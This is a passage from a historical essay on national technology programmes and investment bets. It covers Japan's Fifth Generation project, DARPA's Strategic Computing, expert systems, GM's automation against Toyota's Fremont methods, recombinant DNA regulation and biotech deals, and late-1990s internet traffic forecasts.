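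Bibel put the project's economic impact in 1992 at "probably close to zero". In June that year the government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners, according to a *New York Times* article reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. But the software ran only on ICOT's own machines, so the government had to pay for two more years of work to move it to computers running Unix. The *Times* observed that Japan's ability to stick to a plan, usually considered a strength, had become a liability because the computer industry had changed direction.

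The foreign researchers who evaluated the project that month were much kinder. Bibel called it an outstanding success because it had shown that one logical language could support everything from an operating system to a database. Tick thought its most overlooked achievement was training a generation of computer scientists. Engineers from competing companies had worked together, used electronic mail, published abroad and earned doctorates, all of which were less common in Japanese industry then. Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, most admired the original planning, in which the organisers had consulted experts in Japan and abroad, built a consensus and shared the result with industry.

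These evaluators had ties to the project or sympathy for its aims. Bibel admitted that readers might consider him biased, since he had shared the project's vision from the start, and Tick had worked at ICOT on an American grant. Shapiro (1992), who had shaped ICOT's programming language, described the evaluation workshop as "psychological warfare" by a "Logic Programming Mafia" that wanted the ministry to keep ICOT open. Their praise for the training is still credible, because the *Times*, which had no such ties, also reported that the project had trained hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands. Despite their sympathy, most of the evaluators considered the hardware less important than the software, and some called the heavy spending on it a mistake.

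Treleaven also defended the choice of logic, arguing that no alternative existed in 1982 and that neural networks were "a good seven years away". That excuses MITI's choice of logic, but not its decision to tie a decade of hardware to it. MITI had recently encountered this danger. From 1976 it had spent ¥7.5 billion on tools for automating software production, as Cusumano (1989) recounts in *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology*. The companies wrote their tools for PL/I, a language that never became widely accepted, and for a way of running programs that was already going out of use when the project ended in 1981.

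In 1985 the ministry started Sigma, a more cautious project with about ¥25 billion in public and private funding. Sigma was meant to spread existing programming tools through the industry on ordinary Unix workstations. Cusumano expected it to help because its goals were modest, but few companies adopted it. The ministry had chosen the right kind of computer this time, but customers could already buy it from several manufacturers.

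### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The American response came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which, under an earlier name, had funded Licklider's work on interactive computing. *Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA's plan, proposed spending about $600 million over five years on "machine intelligence". It budgeted $50 million, $95 million and $150 million for the first three years and made later funding depend on progress.

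The two men who created the programme disagreed about how to plan it. Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, wanted to support chips, computer design and AI broadly and then see what applications became possible. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, believed politicians would pay only for something they could picture. DARPA therefore promised three military systems: a self-driving reconnaissance vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a planning system for naval commanders. Work on all three began at about the same time as the research they relied on, because Cooper thought it politically impossible to wait.

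The autonomous land vehicle was the most speculative of the applications. DARPA wanted it to travel more than thirty miles cross-country at up to forty miles an hour. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Clinton Kelly, who managed the applications, asked experienced computer vision researchers what was feasible, found their answers too conservative and "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and the two sides compromised. The Army, the intended customer, saw no pressing need for the vehicle and did not fund its early development. In its first public demonstration, in 1985, the vehicle drove about a kilometre of road at walking pace. DARPA later cancelled it, but a related research vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University continued and contributed to later work on self-driving cars.

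The Air Force was a keener customer for the pilot's assistant, and the project's contractors, Lockheed and McDonnell, agreed to pay half the development costs. In a simulation in March 1988, the assistant dealt with a stuck fuel valve, revised the mission plan and advised the pilot on evading attack. The computer took 180 minutes to do calculations that a pilot would have needed within 30. The managers had planned on faster computers and got them, so speed was the easier problem. The assistant combined five programs, each with its own objective, and they sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. It also could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where they would lead. By 1991 it was clear that the project would not produce a working cockpit system.

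The naval system succeeded. Its developers set up a test room at the Pacific Fleet's base at Pearl Harbor, beside the operational headquarters, and fed it the same data the headquarters received. Officers tried each version and told the programmers what was wrong with it. By 1987 the system could do some planning work in 90 minutes that had previously taken 15 hours. The task suited the technology, since ship movements and fuel stocks reached the computer as text and numbers, whereas the vehicle had to interpret camera images. The Navy had also agreed early to contribute money, so its officers had a reason to make the system useful.

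Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, put total spending on DARPA's programme from 1983 to 1993 at $1.0 billion. DARPA had commissioned their history and later withdrew its funding, so they had no obvious reason to flatter the agency. They conclude that the programme produced many useful components but never combined them into intelligent machines. DARPA made computers with many processors practical, but much of the AI software had to run its steps in sequence and could not use the extra processors. By the late 1980s managers were shifting money towards fast scientific computing. Roland and Shiman complain that the agency never gave Congress a proper account of how the original plan had turned out.

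Several components of Strategic Computing outlasted its goal of machine intelligence. A service called MOSIS made chips for university researchers by combining many designs on one silicon wafer. If fifty designs shared a $50,000 manufacturing run, each team paid $1,000. Kahn had funded MOSIS before Strategic Computing began, and it was useful to anyone designing a chip, whether or not AI succeeded. Speech recognition met or exceeded the 1983 goals. A logistics program called DART helped planners move forces to the Gulf for the war of 1991, and Roland and Shiman report a claim that it repaid everything the programme had spent on AI. They give no calculation, so the claim is better evidence that the military valued DART than of how much it saved.

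The programme's commercial partners carried some of the risk. Thinking Machines, which built one of the most admired parallel computers with DARPA's support, filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Some observers blamed that support, saying it had shielded the company from ordinary customers for too long. Intel, which also received money for parallel computers, had a large chip business to sustain it.

### Alvey and the American research consortium

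In Britain, the Japanese announcement helped revive AI research, which the government had cut back after Lighthill's report. In 1982 a committee led by John Alvey, head of research at British Telecom, recommended a national programme, which began in June 1983. Over five years, the programme put £350 million into chip design, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and easier ways for people to use computers. Industry was to provide almost half the money, according to The Scientist's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration*.

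Oakley, in *Look Back in Alvey*, concluded that the Alvey programme had improved cooperation between companies and universities and created a pool of skilled people, but had produced few commercially successful products. He had directed the programme until 1987, so he had little reason to understate its results. He thought research support was worthwhile only when companies also had good conditions for turning research into products. Stansell reported in *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project* that a committee had asked for another $1.5 billion, partly to pay for applications. The government did not fund anything on that scale.

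American companies also organised a response without the government. In 1982 computer and chip manufacturers founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which opened in Austin, Texas, under Bobby Ray Inman, a retired admiral and former head of the National Security Agency. The members paid for joint research on chip packaging, design software, databases and AI, and at its height MCC spent about $50 million to $75 million a year. IBM, the company Japan most wanted to overtake, did not join.

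MCC produced patents and some useful technology, particularly for packaging and connecting chips, but few major products. Its members competed with one another, so they hesitated to share their best ideas or send their best people, and a member that wanted to use a result still had to develop the product itself. Cyc, the most ambitious AI project, began in 1984 as an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge as rules and facts, one entry at a time. It became a separate company in the mid-1990s, still far from its goal, and MCC's members voted to dissolve the consortium in 2000. MCC's founding also drew attention to the risk that joint research might break competition law, and Congress responded in 1984 by reducing the penalties that such ventures could face. Many later research consortia made use of the new law.

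### Expert systems and Lisp machines

The national programmes coincided with a commercial boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The best-known customer was Digital Equipment Corporation, whose computers came in so many combinations that sales staff often left out a cable or ordered parts that did not fit together. From 1980 an expert system called XCON checked each order and worked out how to assemble it. A typical rule might add another cabinet if the current one had no free slot and the order included another disk controller. Digital estimated that XCON and related systems saved it tens of millions of dollars a year.

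Those savings required constant work. By 1987 XCON had about 6,200 rules, and programmers changed roughly half of them each year because Digital kept releasing new products. A new rule could also interfere with old ones. Digital could justify a permanent team of programmers because it processed thousands of similar orders. A company with a rarer problem had to pay for the same interviews with specialists and the same upkeep, but could spread the cost over fewer decisions.

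Many customers also bought special computers. AI researchers in America usually programmed in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on the computers of the 1970s. Engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology therefore designed machines to run it efficiently, and two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., began selling them. A Lisp machine often cost $70,000 or more and served one person, who got a large screen, excellent tools for finding errors and a computer that no other user could slow down. Few other computers offered all this in the early 1980s, so a Lisp machine was a sensible purchase for a laboratory with difficult programs to write.

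By 1987 a Lisp machine was much harder to justify. Workstations from Sun Microsystems and others cost a fraction as much, ran Lisp about as fast with new compilers, and could also run a company's other software. Sellers of expert systems rewrote their products for ordinary computers because their customers wanted to use them alongside existing databases. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year and Symbolics in 1993. According to Roland and Shiman, DARPA had given its researchers Lisp machines just as the field was turning to workstations, but it soon changed what it bought. DARPA could switch easily because it had bought the machines as research tools, whereas the manufacturers had built their companies around them.

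Two of the leading sellers of expert-system software, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, shrank back to the small markets where they had started. Banks and insurers still screen loan applications and claims with collections of rules, as expert systems did, but they run them as ordinary software and seldom call them AI.

### General Motors and Toyota at Fremont

General Motors lost money in 1980 for the first time since 1921. Roger Smith, who became chairman the following year, expected robots and computers to close the cost gap with Japanese carmakers. In 1982 GM formed a joint venture with the Japanese robot maker Fanuc, and GM planned to have about 14,000 robots by 1990. In 1986 its finance chief pointed out to colleagues that the roughly $35 billion the company planned to invest by the end of 1989 would buy both Toyota and Nissan at current share prices. That sum covered new models and ordinary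 equipment as well as automation.

General Motors opened one of its most advanced new plants, at Hamtramck in Detroit, in 1985 with about 260 robots. Months later it was producing about half as many cars per hour as planned. Journalists reported that painting robots sprayed one another and that the automatic vehicles for delivering parts sometimes failed to move. The company was trying out hundreds of new machines on a working production line, where a fault in one could stop all the others.

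General Motors was meanwhile trying a very different approach at Fremont, California, where in 1982 it had closed a plant known for poor quality, strikes and absenteeism of around 20 percent. Toyota wanted to learn how to manufacture in America, and General Motors wanted a good small car and a chance to study Toyota's methods closely. They agreed to reopen the plant as a joint venture, New United Motor Manufacturing, with Toyota in charge of production. It began building cars in December 1984. Most of its first production workers came from the old plant and belonged to the same union.

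Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared Fremont with a Toyota plant in Japan and a conventional General Motors plant in Massachusetts. Womack, Jones and Roos published the results in 1990 in *The Machine That Changed the World*. The hours below are adjusted for differences between the cars and for how much of the work each plant did itself.

| Plant | Assembly hours per car | Assembly defects per 100 cars | Average stock of parts |
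|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors, Framingham, 1986 | 31 | 135 | 2 weeks |
| Toyota, Takaoka, 1986 | 16 | 45 | 2 hours |
| Joint venture, Fremont, 1987 | 19 | 45 | 2 days |

Within about three years, Fremont had matched the quality of Toyota's production in Japan and come close to its productivity. Framingham was an older plant with little automation, so the table shows what better organisation could achieve but does not test General Motors' robots. The wider study, which covered about 90 assembly plants around the world, is more useful for that. It found that automation accounted for only about a third of the differences in productivity. The most automated plant, in Europe, needed about 70 percent more labour for the same work than the most efficient plant, which was in Japan and had fewer robots. Badly organised plants that automated tended to add about one technician for every assembly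 worker they no longer needed.

At Fremont, any worker could pull a cord to call for help and, if necessary, stop the line. Small teams then looked for the cause of the fault so that the next car would not have it. The plant kept only two days' stock of parts, so workers also found a bad batch quickly, whereas a plant with two weeks' stock might fit hundreds of bad parts before anyone noticed. These changes mainly required training and trust, and the teams could try an improvement one day and abandon it the next.

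Reorganising a plant also prepared it for automation. A person can nudge a slightly misplaced door into position, but a 1980s robot repeated the same movement wherever the door was, so it needed accurate parts and a steady process. Toyota's methods produced these, but many General Motors plants lacked them. A company that installed robots before reorganising paid for them before they could work well.

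Fremont had some advantages that other plants could not easily copy. Its workers had already lost their jobs once and had good reason to cooperate. They also started with one small car that Toyota had already designed and learned to build in Japan. General Motors sent managers to Fremont to learn, but they often returned to plants where supervisors, union officials and suppliers all had reasons to keep the old system. The company was slow to spread the methods, and its share of the American car market fell from about 45 percent in 1980 to about 35 percent a decade later. Workers had not chosen the company's strategy, but they suffered much of the harm from it. General Motors closed Framingham in 1989, and in December 1991 it announced plans to close 21 more plants and cut 74,000 jobs.

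Robots did become essential to car manufacturing. They took over nearly all body welding and most painting, where parts are rigid and the movements repeat exactly. People still do most of the final assembly, which involves flexible cables, carpets and trim. The economists Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels estimated that industrial robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour across 17 countries between 1993 and 2007.

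The electric-car company Tesla bought the Fremont plant in 2010, after Toyota and General Motors had both left. In 2017 and 2018 Tesla tried to automate much of the final assembly of its Model 3, missed its production targets, and removed a complicated network of conveyor belts. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, admitted that "excessive automation" had been a mistake. Tesla then put more people on the line, and within a few years the plant was building over 500,000 cars a year, more than it ever had under Toyota and General Motors.

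## Genetic engineering: research rules and investment, 1974–2020

Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting a gene out of one organism and joining it to DNA from another, often a small loop of bacterial DNA called a plasmid. A bacterium that receives the plasmid copies the foreign gene every time it divides and may also produce the protein that the gene encodes.

Researchers first reported joining DNA from different organisms in 1972. They hoped that bacteria carrying such DNA would one day produce scarce medicines cheaply, but they also feared that the bacteria might escape the laboratory with a dangerous gene, such as one from a cancer virus. The usual host, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut and can swap genes with bacteria that cause disease, so nobody knew how far such a gene might spread.

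### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), an open letter with eleven signers, asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signers conceded that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile research would have to wait. They included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the standard method for splicing genes and were asking for a pause in their own field.

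Many scientists protested, but all observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Observing it was easier because few laboratories could do the work yet and hardly any company depended on it. A few years later, the same pause would have cost investors a lot of money.

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most experiments should go ahead with safeguards, but that a few should still wait, including any with genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, start out strict, and change as researchers learned more. AI developers later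 borrowed the idea of matching safeguards to risk when they tied safeguards to measured capabilities.

The most inventive proposal at Asilomar was to use bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. Researchers could breed a strain that needed nutrients rarely found in nature and died in sunlight or in bile in the gut. This would offer some protection even when nobody knew how dangerous a particular gene was.

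The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had already formed an advisory committee, which first met the day after the conference. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines with four levels of physical containment. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the lowest, P1, as equivalent to an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for some operations, and P3 added inward airflow for the whole room. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. The guidelines also set three levels for how weak the bacteria had to be, and specified a combination of physical containment and bacterial weakness for each type of experiment.

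The guidelines applied only to researchers with NIH money, though other federal agencies soon adopted them and most companies followed them voluntarily. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977 and passed none. Some towns made their own rules. The city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1976 while a board of residents studied the risks. Its members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil, and none knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions.

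### Loosening the rules

In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that *E. coli* K-12, the most widely used laboratory strain, was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. The NIH took another 18 months to act on this, partly because its 1976 guidelines had no procedure for revising them.

The 1978 version of the NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines let anyone propose a change, which the NIH had to publish for comment before the committee voted on it in public. After that, the guidelines changed roughly every three months. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists the main changes.

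| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments; exemption for the least hazardous; a procedure for further changes |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the host in about 80 percent of studies; notice to a local committee instead of the NIH |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for more experiments; simpler notification |
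| July 1981 | Exemption for most work with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Shorter, simpler rules, still compulsory for institutions with NIH money |

In 1981, two committee members proposed making the whole code voluntary. The committee instead voted 17 to 3 for the compromise of April 1982.

In 1979 an NIH team tested the risk directly. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into a weakened strain of *E. coli*, then gave mice the live bacteria by mouth or injection. None of the mice caught the virus. Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant molecules without any demonstrated hazard. This record is weaker evidence of safety than the mouse experiment, because the precautions may have prevented accidents.

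### Were the rules too strict, too narrow or self-serving?

The stronger criticism of the rules is that they burdened some researchers more than others. They may also look excessive, but rules written for an unknown danger probably will if the danger turns out to be small. *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (Stern, 1995) describes how the rules affected the race to produce human insulin in bacteria. Anyone working with natural human DNA needed a P4 laboratory, and almost all of these belonged to the military. Walter Gilbert's group from Harvard had to borrow a British biological weapons laboratory for a month, and after much work there found that its samples had been contaminated before the trip. Axel Ullrich, from the University of California, San Francisco, took his experiment to France and had the same trouble.

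Their competitor Genentech was a new company working in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco. Its chemists built the insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying it from human cells, and the guidelines did not cover synthetic genes. Klee argues in a newsletter that the regulations nearly destroyed Genentech and that the company succeeded largely by dodging them. Stern's account only partly supports this. The rules did slow Genentech's rivals, but Genentech had also chosen the more direct route to a product, while the universities preferred a method that would teach them more about how genes work.

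The exemption for synthetic genes had some logic. Berg and colleagues had worried that DNA from warm-blooded animals might contain hidden viruses, whereas chemists know the full sequence of a gene they synthesize. But the finished bacteria made the same hormone either way, and it seems unlikely that the risks differed enough to justify doing one kind of work in a warehouse and the other in a weapons laboratory.

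Others thought the rules were too narrow. The organisers of Asilomar had focused on accidents and left out biological weapons and the deliberate alteration of human genes. In June 1982 the NIH committee declined to ban the use of recombinant DNA in weapons, reasoning that a 1972 international convention already did. The Soviet Union had signed that convention but was secretly violating it on a large scale, partly through genetic engineering. An extra clause in the American guidelines would hardly have stopped the Soviet programme, but a wider discussion in 1975 might have drawn attention to the danger sooner.

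Senator Edward Kennedy objected in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and then to lift it. The NIH was also promoting the research it policed, as the Atomic Energy Commission had done with reactors. The San Francisco group showed how weak the policing could be. In January 1977 it used a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. When the laboratory's director found out, the group stopped and later repeated the experiment with a certified plasmid, but it never formally reported the breach. The public learned of it from the journal *Science*.

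The advisory committee began with 14 members, all scientists. The 1978 rules enlarged it to 25 and reserved at least six places for people who knew about law, public attitudes, the environment or similar subjects. It later reviewed proposals for human gene therapy, and in 2018 the National Institutes of Health proposed removing the committee's duties from the guidelines.

Given what biologists knew in 1975, strict rules with a promise to revise them were sensible, because a few years' delay did much less harm than an epidemic would have. Keeping the rules strict for 18 months after the Falmouth meeting is harder to defend.

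### Eli Lilly and Genentech

Eli Lilly, an Indianapolis drug company, sold roughly 80 percent of America's insulin. It extracted the hormone from cattle and pig pancreases, and the supply of pancreases was flat or falling. The number of Americans using insulin was growing by 5 to 6 percent a year, fast enough to double in about 13 years. Lilly therefore expected a shortage. It also risked losing its main market if a competitor learned to make human insulin first.

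Boyer and Robert Swanson, a venture capitalist, started Genentech in 1976 with $1,000 of their own, and an investment firm added $100,000. They tested their method on somatostatin, a simpler hormone with no obvious commercial value, before attempting insulin. According to Genentech's *Cloning Insulin*, the company had twelve employees when it made the first human insulin on 21 August 1978 (Stern gives 24 August).

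Lilly had been backing more than one route. That same month it agreed to fund the university group in San Francisco, and it was also making its animal insulin purer, which would please customers whether or not genetic engineering worked. It signed with Genentech on 25 August, only after the experiment had worked. Lilly paid an initial fee of $500,000 for worldwide rights to make and sell the insulin, and agreed to royalties of 6 percent of sales to Genentech and 2 percent to City of Hope, the medical centre near Los Angeles whose chemists had built the gene.

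Lilly's further payments to Genentech depended on benchmarks. The first was easy, since Genentech only had to hand over its plasmids. Later ones required more and purer material. The payments arrived every two or three months and covered much of Genentech's payroll. Genentech badly needed this arrangement because the insulin it had announced to the press was barely detectable. The bacteria made each insulin chain attached to a much larger protein, so only about 5 percent of the product was useful. Its researchers spent 1979 finding a smaller attachment and raising the yield, and Lilly began building pilot plants only when the yield was high enough.

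William Young, an engineer who ran a Lilly factory in Puerto Rico, told the historian Hughes (2006) that Lilly's managers had expected a long wait. But Genentech kept reaching the benchmarks, so they called Young home to prepare for production. Lilly could time its preparations by the benchmarks and did not have to guess in 1978 when the technology would be ready.

American regulators approved the insulin in October 1982, and by the mid-1990s it accounted for more than 60 percent of American insulin sales. The expected shortage of animal insulin never came, but Lilly's plan still worked because doctors and patients wanted human insulin. Novo, a Danish competitor, made human insulin from pig insulin by chemically changing the one amino acid that differs between them.

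The contract worked less well at defining what each company could do with the technology. Lilly used part of Genentech's insulin technology to make growth hormone, and Genentech sued. Lilly eventually paid $145 million to settle that case and a dispute over the 1978 agreement, BioWorld reported. City of Hope also sued Genentech over its 2 percent. One difficulty in that case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cancer Center, Drug Firm Fight Over Biotech Riches*, was that one of the two main negotiators was suffering from memory loss and the other was dead. City of Hope won about $300 million.

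Many other drug companies bought into biotechnology through contracts like Lilly's, paying a small amount at the start and more as a drug passed its tests. Waiting to buy more could be expensive if the partner did well. The Swiss company Roche bought 60 percent of Genentech for $2.1 billion in 1990. In 2009, when Genentech had several of the world's best-selling cancer drugs, Roche paid $46.8 billion for the roughly 44 percent it did not own. Roche might have paid far less by buying the whole company in 1990, but Genentech's most valuable drugs were still years from approval.

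### The "life sciences" companies

In the 1990s several chemical companies made a much larger commitment. Their executives reasoned that if the same genetic knowledge could produce both drugs and crops, one company should own both businesses. Monsanto, an American chemical manufacturer that also owned the drug company Searle, went furthest. It spun off its traditional chemicals business in 1997 and spent about $8 billion on seed companies within a few years. In Europe, Ciba-Geigy and Sandoz merged to form Novartis in 1996, and Hoechst and Rhône-Poulenc merged to form Aventis in 1999.

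The drug and crop divisions shared laboratory methods but little else. Farmers and hospitals buy differently, regulators apply different tests to crops and drugs, and a new drug can earn far more than a new maize variety. European shoppers also turned against genetically modified food in the late 1990s, which made the crop divisions a liability to the drug divisions.

Monsanto had borrowed heavily to buy seed companies. After its planned merger with American Home Products collapsed in 1998, Monsanto merged with Pharmacia & Upjohn in 2000. The combined company kept Searle's drugs and had spun off the crop business as a new Monsanto by 2002. Novartis and Aventis also divested their crop divisions within about two years of Monsanto's merger.

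These companies were right that genetic engineering would succeed in crops. By 2014 American farmers planted genetically engineered varieties on more than 90 percent of their soybean, maize and cotton land. The seed companies therefore kept their value, and Bayer paid about $63 billion for the new Monsanto in 2018. The executives' mistake was to assume that drugs and seeds belonged in one business because they relied on the same science. A few research contracts between a drug company and a seed company could have tested that idea for much less.

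### Was the revolution late?

By the early 2000s governments had been planning for a biotechnology revolution for two decades. In *The myth of the biotech revolution*, Nightingale and Martin (2004) compared research spending in medicine with several measures of what it produced, and found that output had not kept pace. They concluded that medical biotechnology was spreading slowly and in small steps, as most earlier technologies had.

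The American drug industry as a whole followed the same pattern. Members of its main trade association spent about $2 billion on research in 1980 and over $30 billion in 2003, roughly a sevenfold rise after inflation. Regulators approved 12 new drugs in 1980 and about 20 in 2003. Such comparisons are a little unfair to recent research because a drug often takes more than ten years to develop. Much of the money spent in 2003 was for drugs that would appear around 2015.

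Hopkins, Martin and colleagues (2007), in *The myth of the biotech revolution*, extended the argument to changes in clinical practice and in how companies organised their research. They found no support for the expected transformation of health care or the economy, and warned that policy based on that expectation would overestimate the speed and extent of change. The two papers share authors, so neither independently confirms the other. Garattini (2005), in *Disappointing biotech*, examined the therapeutic value of the biotechnology medicines that European regulators had approved between 1995 and 2003 and, as the title indicates, found it disappointing.

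In a 2006 study, Gary Pisano of Harvard Business School added up the accounts of publicly traded biotechnology companies from 1975 to 2004. Their combined revenue had grown enormously, but their combined profit had stayed near zero, and without Amgen, the most successful of them, they had lost money throughout. Pisano thought the companies had copied a way of financing start-ups that suited software, where a developer can find out within a year or two whether a product works. His totals leave out what established drug companies earned from biotechnology, such as Lilly's profits on insulin, and do not measure the benefit to patients. They do show that early investors as a group paid for much of the research and got little of the return.

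Defenders of biotechnology can now point to medicines that were minor or not yet available when these studies appeared. In 1975 César Milstein and Georges Köhler found a way to produce a single antibody in large quantities, but antibody drugs sold widely only from the late 1990s. By 2018 one of them, Humira, which treats arthritis and other immune diseases, was earning about $20 billion a year. Gene therapy had its first approved American trial in 1990 and suffered a severe setback in 1999, when a teenage volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died. American regulators first approved a gene therapy for an inherited disease in 2017.

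Messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the part of the cell that makes proteins, took about as long. Researchers showed in 1990 that mice would produce a protein from injected messenger RNA, and the first messenger RNA vaccines reached the public in December 2020. Moderna, one of the two suppliers, had existed for ten years without selling a product. In 2018 it had opened a factory near Boston to make several experimental medicines. Messenger RNA is made in much the same way whatever protein it encodes, so the company could switch the factory to a vaccine for a virus that was unknown when the factory was built.

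These medicines suggest that "myth" was a poor word for what was happening. The claim about speed holds up better, since each medicine took 20 to 30 years to get from a convincing laboratory result to wide use or first approval. A government that expected biotechnology to change medicine by 2000 misjudged the timing, as would one that wrote it off in 2007.

### Genomics and the forecasts for 2010

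The effort to read all human DNA, the genome, led to a second round of early deals. In 1993 SmithKline Beecham paid $125 million for a share in Human Genome Sciences and access to its database of genes. In 1998 Bayer agreed to pay Millennium Pharmaceuticals up to $465 million over five years to find 225 proteins that new drugs might act on. Celera, which was racing a public project to read the genome, planned to sell subscriptions to its data.

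President Clinton announced a first draft of the genome in June 2000 and said it would revolutionise the treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. The following year Francis Collins, who led the public project, and the geneticist Victor McKusick made the more testable forecast that by 2010 doctors would have predictive genetic tests for as many as a dozen common conditions, and that people could use them to reduce their risks.

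Customers could buy such tests by 2010, but the results were rarely useful. A Boston group led by Nina Paynter combined 101 genetic variants linked to heart disease into a single score and applied it to 19,313 women followed for about 12 years. The score did not improve on ordinary risk factors, and asking about family history worked better. Most common diseases turned out to depend on hundreds of variants with tiny effects, which few people had expected in 2000. Collins wrote in 2010 that the consequences for clinical medicine had "thus far been modest".

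The public project gave its data away, which was an additional problem for the companies that had paid for early access. Celera gave up on selling data as its main business in 2002 and tried to develop drugs. Millennium managed that change better. It had used its high share price to buy smaller companies, and one purchase brought it Velcade, a successful cancer drug developed without its gene database. Human Genome Sciences developed a lupus drug from its own gene research, but regulators approved it only in 2011, 18 years after SmithKline's investment.

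The lasting result was the ability to read DNA. Sequencing one human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 by 2020. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, within weeks of the first known cases, and vaccine designers started from that sequence.

### California's stem-cell institute

In November 2004, the same month Nightingale and Martin published their warning, Californians voted to borrow $3 billion for stem-cell research over ten years. Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, and scientists hoped to use them to replace damaged tissue. President George W. Bush had restricted federal funding for research on them in 2001 because it destroys embryos. BioEdge, a bioethics newsletter, reported the vote alongside Nightingale and Martin's finding of "a substantial mismatch" between policymakers' expectations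 and reality.

The campaign for the measure promised cures and money. Economists hired by its supporters predicted that the state would gain at least $6.4 billion over thirty years in taxes, royalties and lower medical bills. Taxpayers would owe about $6 billion, including interest. By late 2018 the state had received a single royalty payment, of about $190,000.

Lawsuits kept the new California Institute for Regenerative Medicine from selling its bonds until 2007. By then the reason for creating it was weakening. Shinya Yamanaka in Kyoto had turned ordinary mouse cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells in 2006, and did the same with human cells the next year. In 2009 President Obama relaxed the federal restrictions. The institute could adapt because the law let it fund other kinds of stem cells, and it moved much of its money to adult cells and gene therapy.

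By 2020 the institute had supported more than 60 clinical trials, but regulators had not approved any of the cell therapies it funded. It had also paid for early research behind two approved cancer drugs. Its clearest medical success was a treatment for babies born without a working immune system. Doctors remove some of the child's blood stem cells, add a working gene and return the cells. Teams in Los Angeles and London reported in 2021 that all 50 children they had treated this way were alive, and that the treatment had worked in 48. But the company that held the licence had cut its spending on the therapy in 2020, because very few American babies need it each year.

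The institute also put $271 million of the state's money towards twelve research centres, and universities and donors raised the total to over $1 billion. The laboratories can be used for most kinds of cell biology, so their usefulness did not depend on embryonic cells or on any one cure.

In November 2020, with the first $3 billion nearly spent, the institute's supporters asked voters for another $5.5 billion. The 2004 measure had set no results the institute had to reach before asking for more, so voters had no benchmark like those Lilly had set for Genentech. They approved the money with 51 percent of the vote, down from 59 percent in 2004.

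## Fibre-optic networks and digital photography, 1975–2012

In the late 1990s, telephone companies were digging up streets to lay optical fibres, glass strands that carry data as pulses of light. A fibre is "lit" when the lasers and electronics at its ends are working, and "dark" when it is unused. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 had opened the American industry to new competitors just as the public was starting to use the web, and each company had to guess how much traffic its cables would carry.

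### Doubling every 100 days

These companies most often heard that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. The US Department of Commerce printed that figure in an April 1998 report on the digital economy. Six months later, in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko (1998) estimated that traffic was growing by about 100 percent a year, which means doubling every year. Both worked at the research laboratory of AT&T, the long-distance telephone company.

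The two rates lead to networks of very different sizes within three years. The table also includes an estimate by the consulting firm RHK and a forecast by John Sidgmore, an executive at the carrier WorldCom, for his company's network.

| Estimate | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Coffman and Odlyzko | 2 times | 8 times |
| RHK | 3 times | 27 times |
| Sidgmore | 10 times | 1,000 times |
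| Doubling every 100 days | 12.5 times | about 2,000 times |

A company that built for the last row would have had about 250 times as much capacity as yearly doubling could fill.

Anyone could have checked the popular claim with a little arithmetic. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko tested a version in which traffic doubled every three months. If traffic had grown at that rate from its measured level at the end of 1994, each of 500 million users would have been receiving 1.5 million bits per second around the clock by the end of 2000. Most of them had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

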